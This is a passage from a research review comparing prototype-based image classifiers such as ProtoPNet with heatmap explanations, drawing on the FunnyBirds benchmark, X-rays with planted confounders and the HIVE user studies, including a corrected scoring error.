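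A program draws the scenes, so it can redraw one without the bird's beak or one of the background objects. The drop in the classifier's score then shows how much the missing item mattered. Hesse and colleagues removed random parts from the birds in half of the training pictures so that the edited pictures would resemble the training data.

To compare different kinds of explanation, the test converts each one into importance scores for the parts. For a heatmap, the scores inside a part's outline are added up. For ProtoPNet, a rectangle is drawn around each matching patch and filled with that prototype's contribution to the class score, and the rectangles are then added together. Parts that score above a cut-off count as marked, and the program picks the cut-off that best balances marking too much against too little.

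Two of the scores concern backgrounds. Background independence describes the classifier, and is the share of background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%. Distractibility describes the explanation:

*D* = 1 − average of (ignored items that the explanation marks / all ignored items)

An item (a background object or a bird part) counts as ignored if removing it lowers the class score by less than 5%. A high *D* is good, despite the name, and 1 − *D* is a false-alarm rate.

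Two more scores, single deletion and target sensitivity, concern the bird. Single deletion is ½ + ½ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation between the importance the explanation gives each part and the drop in the classifier's score when that part is missing. For target sensitivity, Hesse and colleagues pick two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture, and check whether the explanation for each species favours the two parts that species shares. An explanation unrelated to the classifier would get about 0.5 on either score.

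The overall score is the average of single deletion, target sensitivity and completeness. Half of the completeness score is *D*, and the other half measures whether the explanation marks the parts that determine the label.

### An error in the code

ProtoPNet's published overall score was 0.48. Of the 24 combinations of network and explanation method, only the three with LIME scored lower, and LIME received zeros on two measures because it doesn't rank the parts. ProtoPNet scored 0.24 for single deletion, which implies an average correlation of −0.52. The parts that its explanation ranked higher would then have tended to matter less, whereas an uninformative ranking would give an average correlation near zero.

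In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) objected to the rectangles, which only approximate ProtoPNet's similarity maps. In one of their examples, a rectangle covered almost the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, while the similarity map gave them 0. They proposed adding up the similarity maps instead.

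After the conference had accepted their paper, they found an error in the code that Hesse and colleagues had since released. Fixing it raised ProtoPNet's single deletion score from 0.24 to 0.75 with the rectangles still in place. Switching to similarity maps raised the score further, to 0.83, so the error had lowered it far more than the rectangles had.

The table compares the results. The overall scores for the two corrected versions come from applying the original formula to the corrected figures.

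| Explanation | *D* | Single deletion | Target sensitivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients, VGG-16 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| BagNet | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ProtoPNet, as first published | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
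| ProtoPNet, error fixed | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet, error fixed, similarity maps | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

With both changes, ProtoPNet ranks the bird's parts better than any heatmap method, the best of which scored 0.79. But it still marks 39% of the items that the classifier ignores, and only two of the other 23 combinations did worse. That is the more worrying figure for someone looking for confounders, although *D* doesn't show how many of the false alarms are on background objects rather than on the bird.

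The good ranking may also depend on the network. In Opłatek and colleagues' original experiments, ProtoPNet scored 0.73 for single deletion with a ResNet-50 but only 0.48 with a VGG-19 and 0.49 with a DenseNet-169, both no better than an unrelated explanation would score. These tests used their own version of the protocol, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table. Grad-CAM also varied with the network, but did better on a VGG than on a ResNet.

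BagNet, which ranked first, doesn't clearly belong to either side of the comparison, because its heatmap is part of how it classifies rather than a post-hoc explanation. The network scores small patches of the picture separately, each 33 pixels wide here, and adds up the scores. The heatmap shows these scores. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this structure explains BagNet's success. If so, a small receptive field may matter more than whether the explanation uses prototypes.

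### Patches that miss the bird

Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched to prototypes. Only 51% touched the same part of the bird as the prototype's own patch, so almost half of the matches might pair different parts, such as a beak with a wing. Another 18.5% contained four or five different parts, too many to tell which had matched, and 26.3% touched no part of the bird.

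This classifier barely used the background, although that last figure would alarm an auditor. Its background independence rounded to 1.00, and Hesse and colleagues confirmed that pictures without any bird parts can't be classified better than by guessing. The display most likely put the evidence in the wrong place, as it seems to have done with ProtoTree's leaves and branches. Opłatek and colleagues' correction covers the scores but not this check.

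FunnyBirds can't show whether an explanation would miss a confounded background, because its backgrounds don't predict the species. All but one of the 24 combinations had a background independence of at least 0.99. A program draws the scenes, so researchers could place a particular tree behind one species and repeat the measurements, but Hesse and colleagues did not.

### Newer prototype models on the same birds

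*Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) tested four later prototype models on FunnyBirds. One was ProtoFM, the paper's own model, which trains a small prototype layer on top of a large pretrained vision model and leaves that model unchanged. Another, ST-ProtoPNet, is a variant of ProtoPNet with two kinds of prototypes.

Turbé and colleagues report an overall score of 0.92 for ProtoFM and conclude that it beats all 24 original combinations. But their average also includes accuracy and background independence, which are close to 1 for nearly every model. The overall scores below use the original formula, and ProtoFM ranks just behind BagNet.

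| Model | *D* | Single deletion | Target sensitivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| ProtoViT | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| ProtoFM | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The prototype models' false-alarm rates range from 7% for PIP-Net to 60% for ProtoViT, so comparing these models as a group with heatmaps makes little sense. ProtoFM does about as well as the best heatmap methods, and ProtoViT does worse than nearly all of them.

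PIP-Net's score of zero for target sensitivity is odd, since guessing would give about 0.5. Turbé and colleagues take it to mean that PIP-Net's prototypes often fail to show the features that distinguish the classes. The zero could also come from ties, which the formula counts as failures. PIP-Net used only two prototypes per picture on average, so its explanation for a species it did not choose may often be empty and lead to a tie.

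ProtoFM also revealed a possible confounder that nobody had added on purpose. One prototype it learned from the real bird photographs in CUB responded to text in the picture, such as a signature. Turbé and colleagues flagged this as a potential bias but did not test whether the model relied on it.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses FunnyBirds, to compare heatmap methods related to integrated gradients. *ProtoQuant* reports 0.73 for its own prototypes and 0.48, the uncorrected score, for ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's corrected score is 0.69 or 0.74, which puts ProtoQuant either 0.04 ahead or 0.01 behind.

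### Planted marks on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested whether explanations miss confounders. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart, and added a confounder to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the X-rays of patients who had the condition. The confounder was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted edge that covered part of the bottom of the picture. The test X-rays had the same share of confounders, so relying on the confounder would not lower ordinary performance figures. At 100%, both kinds of classifier had an almost perfect AUC.

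Their main measure is

confounder sensitivity = confounder pixels among the map's top 10% / all confounder pixels

They computed it only for X-rays where adding the confounder changed the classifier's answer, so the classifier clearly relied on the confounder. A map of random scores would get about 0.1. They also compared the maps for the same X-ray with and without the confounder, since the map should change if the answer does.

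Sun and colleagues compared five post-hoc methods, applied to a ResNet-50, with one built-in method, Attri-Net. The post-hoc methods were guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates altered versions of the X-ray to show what would change the answer. For each disease, Attri-Net uses an image-generating network to map what would have to change for the X-ray to belong to the opposite class, then computes the diagnosis from that map with a simple logistic regression. Attri-Net has no prototypes, so its results are weak evidence about ProtoPNet or its successors.

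SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines, probably because it scores whole regions, and a region can cover a small tag more easily than a long thin line. In the example maps, only Attri-Net marked the lines recognisably. Guided backpropagation marked the confounder about as much whether or not the classifier relied on it.

Sun and colleagues see this as support for Rudin's view that interpretable models are better. The support is modest, because one post-hoc method came close and beat the other four. The comparison also involves two classifiers. SHAP's maps of the ResNet-50 tended to mark only the confounder, while Attri-Net's maps also marked signs of an enlarged heart. Both could be right if the ResNet-50 had learned only the confounder and Attri-Net had learned both. Built-in explanations are also not always useful. *Inherently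 Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (2023), which introduced Attri-Net, found that another built-in design, CoDA-Nets, produced similar-looking maps for every disease.

Attri-Net does share one proposed advantage of prototypes. An auditor can inspect the model without a picture that contains the confounder, because Attri-Net provides a typical map for each class as well as maps for single X-rays. In *Attri-Net* (2024), Sun and colleagues trained a model on X-rays with a planted tag reading "CXR-ROOM1", and the words are legible in the typical map for an enlarged heart. They also appear faintly in the map for edema (excess fluid), although the researchers had not linked the tag to that diagnosis. The two conditions often occur together, so the tag may have predicted both. However, the researchers already knew what the tag said, and they left tests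 with people to future work.

### What people made of the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in 19 studies with 50 people each. All four methods explained classifiers of bird species. Few participants could rely on their own knowledge of birds, and the researchers also hid the species names.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last row of the table covers pictures that the model classified correctly.

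| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct answer of four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They doubted wrong predictions more often than right ones, by about 20 percentage points with ProtoPNet, 18 with BagNet, 5 with Grad-CAM and 3 with ProtoTree. Grad-CAM did much better than the other methods on the distinction task. But when the model was wrong, people with Grad-CAM maps picked the correct answer only 26.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. The table of results has no such figure for the prototype models. So neither prototypes nor heatmaps did better overall, and the two prototype models differed greatly from each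 other.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants how similar each prototype looked to the matching patch. For ProtoTree, these ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with the model's similarity scores, so the two were almost unrelated. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, but neither differed significantly from zero. At these correlations, the reported p-values (0.49 and 0.12) correspond to only about ten data points, so the evidence on ProtoPNet is weak. It is consistent with the mismatch that Hoffmann and colleagues found in their JPEG experiment.

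The study's presentation may have hurt the prototype models' results. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, unlike the models' own procedure, and that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. The first objection is serious, because those scores determine the model's answer. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed participants in pilot studies. For ProtoTree, they asked participants to make only the last two decisions in the tree. Even the simplified ProtoPNet study took 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 for Grad-CAM. If a fair presentation is too long for people to follow, that is a drawback for an auditor.

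Kim and colleagues also found that, for Grad-CAM, people's confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with three standard measures of how well the map located the bird. This is a reason not to rely on automatic scores alone, since a method could do well on FunnyBirds without helping anyone.

None of the classifiers in these studies had a planted confounder. Spotting a wrong answer is different from spotting a confounded classifier, which may be right on every picture the auditor has.

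### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No study appears to have given people a prototype model and a heatmap for the same confounder without telling them about it. That would be the decisive comparison, and more recent user studies address other questions:

- *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) had people mark bad concepts in PIP-Net and in a model that uses concepts described in words. The instructions explained the problem with the example of wolves and snow, and told participants to mark any PIP-Net concept that did not focus on the correct object.
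- *ProDG* (2026) asked people to rate how similar a prototype looked to a picture, and to choose which of two prototype explanations matched the picture better.

Repeating Adebayo and colleagues' user study of heatmaps with an extra group that saw prototypes would supply the missing comparison.

Comparing the two kinds of explanation is difficult partly because a prototype model is normally a different classifier from the one the heatmap explains, and may rely on the confounder to a different degree. Methods that add prototypes to a trained classifier without changing its predictions could solve this. *EPIC* (2025) already shows such prototypes next to Grad-CAM and LRP maps for the same bird and dog photographs. If researchers used a classifier that an intervention test had shown to be confounded, they could show one group heatmaps and another group prototypes for the same decisions. Any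 difference in how many people noticed the confounder would then come from the explanations.
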